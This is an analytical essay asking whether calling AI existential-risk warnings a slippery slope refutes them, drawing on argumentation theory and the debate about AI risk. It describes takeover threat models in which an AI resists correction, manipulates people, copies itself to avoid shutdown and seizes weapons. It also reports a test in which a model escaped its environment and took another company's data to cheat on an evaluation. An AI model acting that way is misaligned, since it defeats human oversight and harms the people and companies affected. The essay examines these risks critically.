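# The slippery-slope objection to AI risk and the predictability of future research

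## The objection and the argument it is aimed at

Some researchers and philosophers warn that continued work on artificial intelligence could end in human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. These are existential risks, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Critics often reply that the warning is just a slippery-slope argument. Such an argument opposes a first step because it leads, through further steps, to a bad outcome that nobody can then stop, and textbooks often list it among the fallacies. The AI warning seems to fit this description because scientists would have to make a long series of discoveries and decisions before anything terrible could happen. Nobody knows today what they will discover or decide, so the critics conclude that there is no need to act on the warning.

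Call this reply the dismissal. It runs five inferences together:

1. Slippery-slope arguments are fallacious.
2. The argument that AI threatens humanity is a slippery-slope argument, so it is fallacious too.
3. Each link in the chain needs a further human choice, so the chain as a whole is improbable.
4. Those choices rest on knowledge that nobody has yet, so nobody can predict them.
5. What nobody can predict gives nobody a reason to act.

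All five claims are worth taking seriously, though none is obviously right. Argumentation theorists such as Douglas Walton would reject the claim that all slippery-slope arguments are fallacious, while Karl Popper argued for an earlier version of the claim about future knowledge. Some of the five could also be true even if others are false. For example, long chains of choices could be improbable even if slippery-slope arguments are not fallacious, so someone who loses the argument about fallacies can still make the one about probability.

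The dismissal also has some internal tension. Calling the chain improbable means forecasting what scientists will choose, so someone who believes that nobody can forecast those choices has given up the obvious way to call them unlikely. Perhaps any one path into the future is unlikely simply because there are so many, but that needs further argument.

### The AI-risk argument

The objection is aimed at an argument about losing control of AI systems, which is not the only reason to worry about AI. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treat accidents and misuse as a separate pathway. One of their examples is a drug-design system that proved easy to repurpose to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. That danger depends on few further discoveries, so the objection barely applies to it.

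The argument about loss of control, the AI-risk argument for short, comes in several versions. In plain words it has five premises:

- (A) Developers build agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals through many steps with little supervision. *Depends mainly on choices.*
- (B) Developers hand AI research over to AI systems, and this work produces a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. *Depends on choices and on how the systems behave.*
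- (C) Developers deploy such systems before they understand what goals the systems have acquired. *Depends on choices.*
- (D) Some of these systems have goals that conflict with human interests, and they gather resources and resist correction because both help with almost any goal. *Depends on how the systems behave.*
- (E) Humans who try to stop such a system fail, and the result is extinction or a permanent loss of control. *Depends mainly on how the systems behave.*

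The objection is about human choices, so it applies to the first three premises but barely to the last two. Even someone who could predict every laboratory's decisions would not know whether a superintelligence would resist correction.

The premises also rest on different kinds of reasons. Swoboda and colleagues base the claim about conflicting goals first on the difficulty of specifying what people want, which they illustrate with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. They add instrumental convergence, a thesis associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that staying in operation, keeping its final goal and acquiring resources will usually help a system achieve that goal, whatever it is. The idea of runaway automated research comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described a machine that improves its own intelligence, becomes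 better at improving it, and so far surpasses human intelligence.

Even building agents is not purely a matter of choice. Grace (2022) outlines the same case in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* and gives an economic reason to expect systems with goals, which is that they save their users the work of deciding how to reach an objective. But she also lists the possibility that training produces such systems when nobody intended it. Grace then raises objections to the case, mostly to its claims about how AI systems would behave. A system might reliably tidy a house or run a company's marketing without seizing every opportunity to further that end. And an AI system whose values differ slightly from human ones might be no worse than a human stranger, whose values also differ from one's own. Grace points out that nobody knows how close the values would need to be. These objections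 are serious, and none of them depends on scientists being unpredictable.

The number of steps in the argument for AI risk depends partly on who states it. Grace's outline has three steps. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The shorter versions require no fewer assumptions but combine several in one sentence, so a critic who wants to count the steps has to separate those assumptions first.

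By late 2026, developers have taken the step to agents and part of the step to automated research, but none has built a superintelligence. Companies sell agents that complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. At the leading laboratories, AI systems write most of the code and do a growing share of the research.

### What a charge of fallacy can show

Logicians distinguish formal from informal fallacies. A formal fallacy has a defective logical form, so it fails whatever its subject. One example is the argument that if a company has built a superintelligence, it owns large data centers, and this company owns large data centers, so it has built a superintelligence. An argument of the same form about bakeries and ovens would also fail.

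An informal fallacy is an error in an argument's content or support, and an argument can contain one even if its form is valid. For example, someone might argue that either governments ban all AI or humanity dies out, that governments will not ban all AI, and that humanity will therefore die out. This argument is valid, but its first premise leaves out everything between the two extremes.

When a slippery-slope argument is fallacious, the fallacy is informal. "If A then B, and if B then C, so if A then C" is a valid form, however many links it has. The argument fails when the speaker gives too little reason to believe one of the links, or treats links that are only likely as certain. A critic therefore can't reject the AI-risk argument for its form alone, and has to say which link is weak and why.

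Even if a critic shows that the argument for AI risk rests on a slippery-slope fallacy, it does not follow that humanity is safe. Inferring that a conclusion is false because someone argued badly for it is a formal fallacy called the argument from fallacy. For example, "Paris is in France because all large cities are in France" is a bad argument for a true conclusion.

One can fairly make the more modest claim that a failed argument lends no support to its conclusion. If the AI-risk argument failed, and if it were the only reason anyone had to expect a catastrophe, that expectation would be unsupported. But this would not show that a catastrophe is improbable, let alone safe to ignore. The dismissal relies on its later inferences, about long chains and unpredictable choices, to reach those conclusions. Likewise, a flaw in the dismissal does not show that AI is dangerous.

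The philosopher William Lycan has used the name "fallacy fallacy" for the habit of calling an opponent's view fallacious without showing any error in the reasoning. Someone who answers a warning about AI only by calling it a "slippery slope" is doing this.

### Who argues this way

The slippery-slope label appears mostly in informal debate, where people apply it to AI warnings in passing. Critics who write at length tend to object to the chain of steps without calling it a slippery slope. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists many positions that imply nobody needs to worry about superintelligence, but it has no entry for slippery slopes. It also notes that many skeptics base their view on a single sub-issue.

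Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent critic of AI risk warnings, uses the phrase "slippery slope" about censorship rather than AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code which people own and control. He also called the warnings "non-scientific" and asked what observation would refute them. In the same essay, as Gordon (2023) reported in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, he warned that moderating even "egregiously terrible" content puts platforms on a slippery slope toward demands for ever more censorship. He may be right about both AI and censorship, since pressure groups may be a stronger force than anything that pushes AI toward catastrophe. But anyone who accepts his warning about censorship cannot also hold that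 all slippery-slope arguments are fallacious.

The clearest statement of the objection to the chain itself is *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, a 2017 Scientific American column by Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine. Shermer wrote that every doomsday scenario depends on a series of conditions, and that if any of them fails there is no apocalypse. He quoted a 2014 list by the engineer Alan Winfield: if we build AI equal to humans, if it comes to understand fully how it works, if it improves itself into a superintelligence, if it starts to consume resources, and if we fail to pull the plug, then we may have a problem. Winfield judged the risk improbable, though not impossible. The first and last conditions are about what people do, but the middle three are about the machine, so even this chain is not made up only of scientific choices.

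In their survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who reject such skepticism, call Shermer's point incorrect because AI already does harm and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. This answer is weak because Shermer was writing about an apocalypse, and present harms do not show that any of the steps leading to one will happen.

The argument that Swoboda and colleagues call "checkpoints for intervention" focuses on human choice. They trace it to several sources, among them the psychologist Steven Pinker, who advised against building a doomsday computer, and Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Blake Richards and three co-authors. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it runs on, automated the whole economy, gave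 it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failed to switch it off. Humans can intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that the checkpoints after a superintelligence is built would offer little protection, because such a system could obtain resources by manipulation, break into weapons facilities and copy itself before anyone could switch it off. That leaves the decision whether to build it, when people would have to recognize the danger in time and then cooperate. The reply about the later checkpoints depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, so it will not persuade a critic who thinks no real system will ever have such powers. A simpler problem with the objection is that dismissing the risk requires showing that humans probably *will* prevent the outcome, and a list of opportunities supports only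 the conclusion that they *can*.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, disputes the steps themselves in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026). He describes the case for alarm as a "series of pillars" and says that each is mostly or entirely false. The pillars are that intelligence is a measurable quantity on which machines and people can compete, that AI systems could improve themselves without limit, and that they would develop goals of their own. He argues against unlimited improvement by observing that nearly all processes level off; a programmer can make a browser fetch a page faster and faster, but never before the user asks for it. That is true, but it leaves open whether the limit is near human ability or far above it.

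Kaplan's discussion of goals cites a security test in which OpenAI disabled a model's safeguards and told it to pursue advanced attacks. The model left its test environment and took information from another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the evaluation. Kaplan finds this reassuring because the model then finished its assigned task and reported back. But the AI-risk argument requires only that systems adopt harmful means to goals they already have, even if no new goals arise spontaneously. The incident is an example of such behavior, though a limited one because OpenAI had removed the safeguards and asked for attacks.

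Other critics argue from uncertainty. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said the "future is so uncertain" that nobody can usefully consider such concerns yet, and the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing specific safety mechanisms now to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Littman did not object to raising awareness and scoping out possibilities. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* comes closest to the last inference of the dismissal when it recommends that "we ought to dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores".

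In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) offer some evidence that optimistic conclusions about AI rest on about as many premises as pessimistic ones. They used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and had two people check a sample. Pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47. The gap is small, though a count of premises is not a count of independent conditions, and podcast guests are not a random sample of experts. On existential risk, the guests differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what.

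Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, is one of the optimists. His reasons, according to Koçak and colleagues, include the expectations that everyone will have an AI assistant clever enough to filter out manipulation by hostile AI, and that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too fast for any one actor to gain a lasting advantage. Both are forecasts about what researchers will build and share. If nobody can predict the choices of future scientists, that undermines these forecasts as much as it undermines the warning.

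## When a slippery-slope argument is a fallacy and when it is not

The dismissal begins with the claim that slippery-slope arguments are fallacious, a belief that logic textbooks have done much to spread. Monroe Beardsley listed them among the informal fallacies in a 1966 textbook, though he added in a later edition that some of them are good arguments. Most textbook authors still list them as fallacies. The label is fairly recent. *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (Walton, 2015) reports a search of Google's collection of scanned books for "slippery slope fallacy" that found nothing for 1960, then a tenfold rise that peaked in the 1990s.

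Textbook authors also disagree about what the fallacy is. Govier's *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments?* (1982) compared applied logic texts and found competing diagnoses of the error and four types of argument under the one name. A defense should therefore start with a definition and preferably an example that most people would accept as sensible. Walton complained that he could hardly find such an example in the literature, so he made one up.

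### Walton's scheme

A slippery-slope argument, as Walton defines it, belongs to a conversation in which one person is thinking of doing something and another warns against it. In his example, someone at a party offers a student called Alice a free sample of heroin. Her father, Bob, has always told her never to take drugs. He now reads up on addiction and gives her a more careful argument, which has six premises:

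1. Initial premise: the agent is considering a first action, A₀. Alice is thinking of taking heroin once.
2. Sequential premise: A₀ would lead to A₁, A₁ to A₂, and so on up to Aₙ. If Alice takes heroin once and sees no harm from it, she will very likely take it again.
3. Indeterminacy premise: somewhere in the sequence lies a gray zone, a stretch whose beginning and end nobody can specify. Some people become addicted very easily and others control their use for a long time, so Alice cannot know which dose would be the decisive one.
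4. Control premise: until some point in the gray zone, the agent can still stop. At first Alice could give up the drug whenever she liked.
5. Loss of control premise: beyond that point the agent has to keep going until Aₙ. Once Alice is addicted, she cannot stop.
6. Catastrophic outcome premise: Aₙ is something to avoid if at all possible. Alice could lose her friends, her career, her health or her life.

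Bob concludes that Alice should not take heroin even once. Most people would call this good advice, and one good slippery-slope argument is enough to refute the claim that they are all fallacious. Bob's argument gives Alice a strong reason to follow his advice, but it doesn't prove that heroin would ruin her life. Walton notes that medical help may interrupt the sequence, so the premise about losing control holds generally but not always. Like most practical arguments, Bob's could still be defeated by new information.

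Alice might reply that she will stop in time, but she does not know when she would have to stop. Walton says that the thought "I can stop at any point" is true at first but becomes false later, at a moment the person cannot foresee. Each dose that does no harm also makes the thought more convincing.

The gray zone resembles the paradox of the heap, an ancient Greek puzzle. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so it seems that one could keep taking grains until only one is left and still have a heap. Some slippery-slope arguments apply this reasoning to ethics and conclude that anyone who permits A must permit B, because no sharp line divides them. Philosophers widely agree that such arguments fail, according to *Slippery Slope Arguments* (Jefferson, 2014), which gives the example of speed limits. A limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as a limit of 30,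 but this doesn't make every speed equally safe. Arguing this way is a fallacy on any topic. Bob doesn't commit it, because he uses the blurred boundary only to explain why Alice can't plan her exit, and never says that one dose is as bad as addiction.

Walton uses the word "drivers" for the forces that make each further step harder to resist. In the heroin example, pleasure leads Alice to repeat the first dose, which supports the sequential premise, and the pain of withdrawal later keeps her from stopping, which supports the premise about loss of control. Drivers can also work through reasoning. In 1989 the US Supreme Court considered the case of Gregory Lee Johnson, who had burned an American flag at a political demonstration. Justice William Brennan argued that if the government could reserve the flag for approved messages, it would have no clear place to stop. It might also forbid people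 to burn state flags, copies of the presidential seal, or the Constitution, and judges would have to choose among these symbols by their own political preferences and impose those preferences on everyone else. The drivers here include the binding force of precedent, the vagueness of terms such as "free speech", and the principle that courts should treat similar cases alike.

A critic of Brennan could answer that judges can stop at the national flag. This answer appeals to a bright line, a clear rule that would stop the slide. Walton considers the search for a bright line one of the most important ways to question a slippery-slope argument, and he points out that legislators and courts often find one. He even allows critics to rely on a line that they cannot yet describe. That seems too generous, since expecting that somebody will find a line is also a prediction and needs support. A clear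 line may also fail to hold. Alice could decide to stop after three doses, but the drug would weaken her ability to do so.

*Slippery Slopes Revisited* (Hinton 2020) reproduces five questions that Walton drew up in 2017 for testing slippery-slope arguments. Which intermediate steps has the speaker stated? Which further steps would make the sequence plausible? Which links are weakest? Does the speaker mean that the outcome must follow, or only that it probably will? Has the speaker shown that the outcome is catastrophic? Hinton objects that only the last question can defeat an argument, because the other four are only requests for information. That objection is fair, but slippery-slope arguments often lack this information.

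People often state only the first and last steps of a slippery-slope argument, as in the warning that voluntary identity cards in Britain will end in compulsory ones. Walton calls such arguments compressed and thinks they are weak until their proponents fill in the steps. He says the same of the warning that a British fertility law would lead to "designer babies". Until the steps are filled in, a listener may reasonably decline to accept the warning. Filling them in also commits the proponent to one version of the argument. LaFollette (2005) observes in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that people who rely on slippery slopes may use several formulations and may switch to another when someone objects to the first.

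Walton also considers a complaint that resembles the dismissal's later inferences, which is that slippery-slope arguments are about the distant future, so perhaps nobody can prove or disprove them. He finds this too harsh, because people use predictions whenever they judge an action by its consequences, for example when they read the side effects on a bottle of medicine. But he accepts that distance makes an argument harder to support and that an argument with a long slope needs a lot of evidence.

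This answers the demand for proof, which hardly any practical decision could meet. It helps less with warnings about unprecedented events. Bob can cite many earlier addicts' experiences, but someone giving such a warning has to rely on analogies and on reasons to expect each step. Walton says that the available evidence must be good enough, but he gives no method for weighing it.

### A dispute about the name

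Hinton denies that Bob's warning is a slippery-slope argument. In his view, an addict who takes another dose is not making a reasoned decision, so predicting addiction is the same kind of prediction as saying that water will boil when someone heats it. He classes the warning as an ordinary argument from negative consequences, the wider class of arguments that reject an action because of its bad effects. He would reserve the term "slippery slope" for cases where accepting one proposal means giving up the principle people need to resist later ones.

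Hinton's own scheme has three premises. The first is that accepting proposal *a* means breaking a principle *p*. The second is that people need *p* to argue against proposals *b*, *c* and so on up to *z*, and the third is that *z* is clearly undesirable. He applies the scheme to the claim that same-sex marriage would lead to marriages with children, close relatives or animals. Same-sex marriage does break the principle that marriage is between a man and a woman, and nearly everyone thinks the predicted marriages are undesirable. But the second premise fails because the prohibitions on those marriages never depended on that principle. A man may not marry his sister or a female animal, for example. Hinton is less sure about the argument that legal euthanasia would leave doctors without a defense against assisted suicide on demand. He thinks all three of its premises are open to question but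 none is obviously false.

Hinton is probably right that Walton's definition leaves out many arguments that people call slippery slopes, including those in which the first step already commits a person to the rest. But this does not show that slippery-slope arguments are fallacious. Even if Bob's warning is a different kind of argument, its strength still depends on the evidence about addiction, and Hinton designed his own scheme to separate reasonable slippery-slope arguments from unreasonable ones.

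### How one decision makes another more likely

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope much more broadly in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), as any situation in which decision A, which you might find appealing, materially increases the probability that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. This definition does not require a gray zone or a long series of small steps. Rizzo and Whitman similarly argue in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003) that accepting one argument makes people more likely to accept the next, without making that acceptance inevitable or even highly likely.

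In Volokh's definition, "others" make the later decision. This matters because a common reply to slippery-slope arguments is that society can allow A now and draw a line before B when the time comes. Volokh answers that the people who decide later may not want to draw the line there. Opponents of B could then be outvoted even if A and B are logically distinct.

He illustrates this with the fear that gun registration could lead to gun confiscation. He lists six ways this might happen. For example, registration could lead people to see gun ownership as a privilege, or it could give political momentum to supporters of gun control. He finds only two of the six fairly plausible, and neither depends on anyone changing their mind about guns. The first is that the government would know which homes to search, which would make confiscation cheaper. The second is that registration might give the police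 legal grounds to search the homes of registered owners, whereas searching every home would violate the US Constitution.

Volokh works through the effect of cost with an invented vote on street cameras. Suppose that 20% of voters want no cameras at all, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60% want cameras with both. Suppose also that 30% of the people in each of the two groups that like cameras would vote against them because they cost too much. The votes then come out as follows:

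| Proposal | Situation at the time | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras with face recognition and archives | No cameras yet | 42% |
| Cameras only | No cameras yet | 56% |
| Add face recognition and archives | Cameras already installed | 60% |

The full system loses if its supporters propose it all at once, because only 42% of voters (70% of the 60% who like it) are willing to pay for it. Plain cameras win with the help of voters who want only those. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears and all of the 60% vote for the rest, so the moderate voters have helped to bring about the result they like least.

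Another mechanism depends on voters' wish to see laws enforced. Volokh imagines a country where marijuana is legal and changing the law takes 55% of the vote. A strict ban would fail with 50%, but a mild ban passes with 60%. Some voters who opposed any ban dislike unenforced laws even more, so they now join the supporters of strict enforcement, who win with 60%. A proposal to legalize marijuana again would then get only 50%, so the country can't go back, even though no voter's preferences have changed. This is close to Walton's loss of control, except that no individual has lost self-control.

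These examples use invented figures, so they show how a slope can work but not how often it does. Volokh does not think that every possible slope is a reason to refuse the first step. He notes that people accept police departments even though a police force can become the instrument of a police state. He adds that slippage is unlikely where voters are fully rational, have unlimited time, and rank their options so that those at each extreme prefer the middle option to the opposite extreme.

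He also thinks bright lines may make moderate measures easier to adopt if later majorities cannot easily move those lines. Many people who think gun registration is a good idea might still vote against it because they fear confiscation. If the courts firmly protected a right to own guns, these people could support registration with less worry.

### Probability and loss

Volokh asks how likely A is to lead to B and how much one dislikes B. The psychologists Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford built these two questions into a general account of argument strength. Their 2006 paper, *The Slippery Slope Argument*, takes a Bayesian approach, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people revise as they learn more. On this approach, a fallacy is an argument that gives weak support to its conclusion. Two arguments with the same structure can therefore differ greatly in strength,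 so it makes little sense for textbooks to condemn a whole type of argument.

A slippery-slope argument recommends a decision, so its strength depends on values as well as probabilities. According to Corner and colleagues, it depends on the probability of the bad outcome B given the first step A, written P(B|A), and on how bad B would be. An unlikely outcome can still justify caution if it is bad enough.

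A decision requires one more quantity, because B might happen even if nobody takes the first step. Let L be the loss if B happens, and assume that it is the same whichever way B comes about. For a person who does A, the expected loss from B is P(B|A) × L. For a person who refrains, it is P(B|not A) × L. The part of the loss that is due to A is the difference between them:

Expected loss due to A = [P(B|A) − P(B|not A)] × L

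Suppose a town council is considering street cameras that would be worth $5 million to the town. Opponents warn that the cameras will lead to constant face recognition in public places, which would do $100 million in damage. They are right that this is very likely if the council installs the cameras, with a probability of 0.90. But shops, banks and train stations are adopting the technology anyway, so the probability is 0.88 even without the council's cameras. The cameras therefore add an expected loss of (0.90 − 0.88) × $100 million, or $2 million. This is less than their $5 million benefit, so the warning fails as an argument against them.

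In another town, only the council could introduce face recognition. The probability that it will be introduced is only 0.10 with the cameras and 0.01 without them, so the expected loss due to the cameras is 0.09 × $100 million, or $9 million. This council should refuse the cameras, although face recognition is nine times less likely here than in the town that should go ahead. People who argue about slippery slopes tend to discuss only P(B|A), but they also need P(B|not A) to tell whether the risk of B is a reason against A.

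The two probabilities have to describe what would happen if one chose A and if one did not. Historical records can be misleading evidence for them. Volokh mentions that governments in England, New York City and Australia registered guns and later confiscated some, but he concedes that nobody can be sure the registration helped cause the confiscation. If a government already intends to confiscate guns, it has good reason to register them first, so the two would often occur together even if registration had no effect.

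A critic can also dispute whether the predicted outcome would be a loss. Hinton imagines a nineteenth-century gentleman who warns that if women get the vote, there could one day be a woman prime minister. His prediction is accurate, but he is wrong to count the outcome as a loss. Jefferson reports a more general argument by the philosopher Thomas Douglas that if future generations will think B acceptable, that is some evidence that B *is* acceptable, so the more likely the slide, the less likely its end is bad. This has some force when people change their minds after reflection. As Jefferson replies, it does not cover the common case where the feared outcome happens because people who already hold different values get their way. Douglas's argument would not reassure Alice either, since coming to approve of addiction is not why addicts take heroin.

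A large L can also be abused, because anyone can make a slippery-slope argument look stronger by imagining a worse ending. Walton warns that frightening arguments of this kind are easily used to manipulate people. The formula offers some protection because the ending counts only in proportion to the difference A makes. But this difference may be very hard to estimate, especially if B lies at the end of many steps whose probabilities have to be combined.

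### What people find convincing

Corner and colleagues tested whether people respond to probability and loss when judging slippery-slope arguments. In their first experiment, 60 psychology students at Cardiff University each read four such arguments and rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 10. The topics were identity cards, voluntary euthanasia, newspaper deliveries to a small shop, and mail deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. The researchers independently varied whether the route to the bad outcome was probable or improbable and whether the outcome was moderately or very bad.

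In the strongest version of the euthanasia argument, the feared result was "medical murder", and the British Medical Association warned that doctors would find it hard to write clear guidelines. The weakest version was that some patients would feel their lives were less worthwhile, and the association said that most patients were unconcerned.

Students found the arguments clearly more convincing when the route was probable, and also when the outcome was very bad. The formula multiplies probability by loss, so its most specific prediction is that a rise in probability should matter more when the loss is large. Corner and colleagues found no statistically significant interaction of this kind. They suspect that they had too few participants, and say that they found the interaction in later work. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people consider both factors, but gives less support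 to the claim that they multiply them.

Their second experiment, again with 60 students, tested whether a slope can be real. The students read about a fictitious Finnish scheme that protected land from development if it had an unusually high number of large animal species. Areas with 114 and 149 species had failed to qualify, and areas with 224 and 259 had qualified. The question was whether an area with 179 should qualify. Before answering, half of the students who made this decision learned that an area with 194 species had qualified, and the other half learned that one with 218 had.

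When the newly protected area had 194 species, 11 of 15 students also protected the area with 179, but when it had 218, none of 15 did. This pattern makes sense because 179 is closer to 194 than to 149, but closer to 149 than to 218. An authority had moved the boundary of the category for the next borderline case by admitting an earlier one.

The remaining 30 students rated a housing association's warning that protecting the first area would lead to protection for the area with 179 species. They found it more convincing when the first area had 194 species (average rating 4) than when it had 218 (2.6). So the argument seemed stronger in the same circumstances in which other students did slide. Later experiments by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, also found that the more alike the beginning and end of a slope are, the more likely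 people are to put both in the same category.

This is good evidence that one mechanism exists, though in a very simple setting where species counts make similarity easy to measure. Similarity is rarely that easy to measure in moral questions. Jefferson also argues that if A and B are so similar that people would slide from one to the other, someone who objects to B may well object to A already. That person should say what is wrong with A, and the slope is then at most an additional argument.

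Anderson et al. (2025) studied who finds slippery-slope arguments logical. They ran 15 studies with participants from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile, including one that examined Reddit comments. Most participants judged everyday examples, such as the warning that one cookie tonight means ten tomorrow and soon 15 regained pounds. Politically conservative participants rated these arguments as more logical than liberal participants did. The association was modest, averaging 0.24 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. People with extreme political views did not differ consistently from moderates.

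Anderson et al. attribute the difference partly to intuitive thinking. In one experiment, they told some participants to think carefully and made them wait ten seconds before answering. The average rating fell from 4.49 to 4.00 on a nine-point scale. In another, they removed the middle of each argument, so that Dan went straight from spending an extra $5 to being broke, without first spending an extra $20. Participants found the shortened arguments less logical.

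These studies do not show that slippery-slope arguments are bad reasoning, even if intuitive thinkers and conservatives like them. Anderson et al. measured how logical the arguments seemed and did not check whether the predictions were true. They took most of their examples from logic textbooks and philosophy websites, where authors often choose weak arguments to illustrate a fallacy. Careful thought rightly lowered participants' ratings of the claim about the cookie, but it might well leave their opinion of Bob's advice unchanged.

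A detailed story is never more probable than its ending alone. Dan, for example, cannot be more likely to go broke through the extra $20 than to go broke at all. But the middle step, which the shortened arguments leave out, can give a reason to expect the ending, as Walton asks proponents to do. Participants may have been responding sensibly to a reason, or they may have been taken in by a vivid story, and we can't tell which from their ratings.

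### Should people give up slippery-slope arguments?

The philosopher David Enoch thinks that even people who recognize good slippery-slope arguments should not use them. He explains in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001) that these arguments rely on people's imperfect ability to make distinctions and act on them. Someone may see clearly that A is acceptable and Z is not, and still drift from A to Z. A slippery-slope argument is therefore stronger when people are worse at keeping to the distinction it concerns.

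Enoch then applies the same reasoning to slippery-slope arguments themselves. People are also imperfect at telling which distinctions they keep to well, so they will fail to separate the strong arguments from the weak. If they allow themselves the strong ones, they will slide into using weak ones and may reject useful policies for no good reason. He concludes that it would be better to avoid slippery-slope arguments altogether.

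Enoch's argument is ingenious, and defenders of slippery slopes cannot reject it merely because it is a slippery-slope argument. But it cannot support the dismissal's first inference. Enoch recommends a policy about which arguments to use. He does not claim that every slippery-slope argument is unsound, which would make his own unsound too.

Whether the policy is good depends on the same quantities that matter for any other slippery slope. Using strong slippery-slope arguments does harm only to the extent that it leads people to use *more* weak ones, and people would still use some weak ones even if every careful speaker gave up the strong ones. The policy also has drawbacks, since Bob could not give Alice his best argument, and the voters who want only plain cameras could not warn each other about the later vote. Enoch believes that avoiding slippery-slope arguments completely would still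 work out better overall, but this is a factual claim that is hard to test.

Experiments by Corner and colleagues provide some evidence about whether people are as bad at judging slippery-slope arguments as Enoch supposes. According to Jefferson, Corner and colleagues are optimistic that the results show people can tell good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones. The students in the experiments gave arguments higher ratings when the outcome was more probable and more harmful, as a sensible judge would.

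Jefferson is more doubtful, because judgments of similarity are subjective, particularly in moral matters. People who regard same-sex marriage as deeply unnatural may sincerely believe that marriage between species is the next step, because they miss distinctions that are obvious to everyone else. Her doubt seems justified, since the students in the first experiment read scenarios that contained clues about how likely the outcome was, while people in real disputes usually disagree about that likelihood.

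Enoch's worry may justify a weaker rule. If many slippery-slope arguments in public debate are bad, a listener has some reason to distrust the next one before examining it. Nobody seems to have counted how many are bad, and the proportion probably varies a good deal by subject. Jefferson advises judging each argument separately, by asking whether the speaker secretly objects to the first step and whether particular groups are already pushing for the later ones. General distrust is reasonable toward a warning that consists only of a first step and a catastrophe, but it should count for much less once someone has described the steps between them and given evidence for each.

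## Whether the AI-risk argument is a slippery-slope argument

The dismissal's second inference is that the AI-risk argument is a slippery-slope argument. Whether this is true depends on who makes the argument, because people who expect a catastrophe describe different routes to it.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die (quoted in Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process in which people give AI systems one function after another until they can't take those functions back. Other writers worry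 most about the race to automate AI research itself.

The table compares the three with Walton's scheme. All end in extinction or a permanent loss of control, so they share the premise about a catastrophic outcome.

| | Conditional claim | Gradual disempowerment | Research race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Building a superintelligence | Giving AI systems work and decisions that people used to handle | Letting AI systems write code and run experiments |
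| Drivers | None needed after the first step | Competition, lower costs, people's shrinking bargaining power | Competition, and better models that make the next handover easier |
| Gray zone | None in the claim itself | The years when human influence is shrinking but could still recover | The period when people review the work but understand less and less of it |
| Point of lost control | At the first step or soon after | When people can no longer command resources or change policy | When people can't judge what the systems are building, or can't stop |
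| Better supported | Companies want to build it, and nobody fully understands current models | The drivers and the first handovers | The first step and the companies' plans |
| Mostly asserted | It would have lethal goals and would win | People could not reverse the process | The process would continue as far as superintelligence |

### One step or many

The conditional claim is an argument from negative consequences, not a slippery-slope argument. It links one act to one bad result, as a parent does when telling a child not to drink bleach, with no steps in between that might be hard to resist.

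Yudkowsky and Soares use the conditional claim to argue for stopping now, and that argument is a slippery-slope argument even though the claim itself is not. A company could accept the claim and still propose to build ever stronger systems, stopping just before the fatal one. Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop much earlier. According to Collier's *More Was Possible*, they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, whereas companies train leading models on tens of thousands. The main reason to stop so early is that nobody can tell beforehand which system will be the fatal one, and this is Walton's indeterminacy premise.

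That case depends on what developers can test. The discussion under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's distinction between "Before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "After", when it would succeed if it tried. Developers can test their safety methods only Before, but the methods have to work After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to learn whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. He may behave well only because the townspeople can still refuse him the job.

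Collier replies that the book's talk of "one shot" assumes a fast takeoff, meaning a sharp jump from below human ability to far above it. She finds only two sentences on fast takeoff in the introduction and no defense of it anywhere. If AI improves continuously, she argues, developers will have more than one chance. Yudkowsky has denied that his argument depends on a fast takeoff. One defender of this position, in the online debate about MIRI's essay *The Problem*, imagines a city raising a dragon. Even if the dragon takes ten years to grow up, its keepers must still infer how it will behave once it can burn the city from their experience with it when it couldn't.

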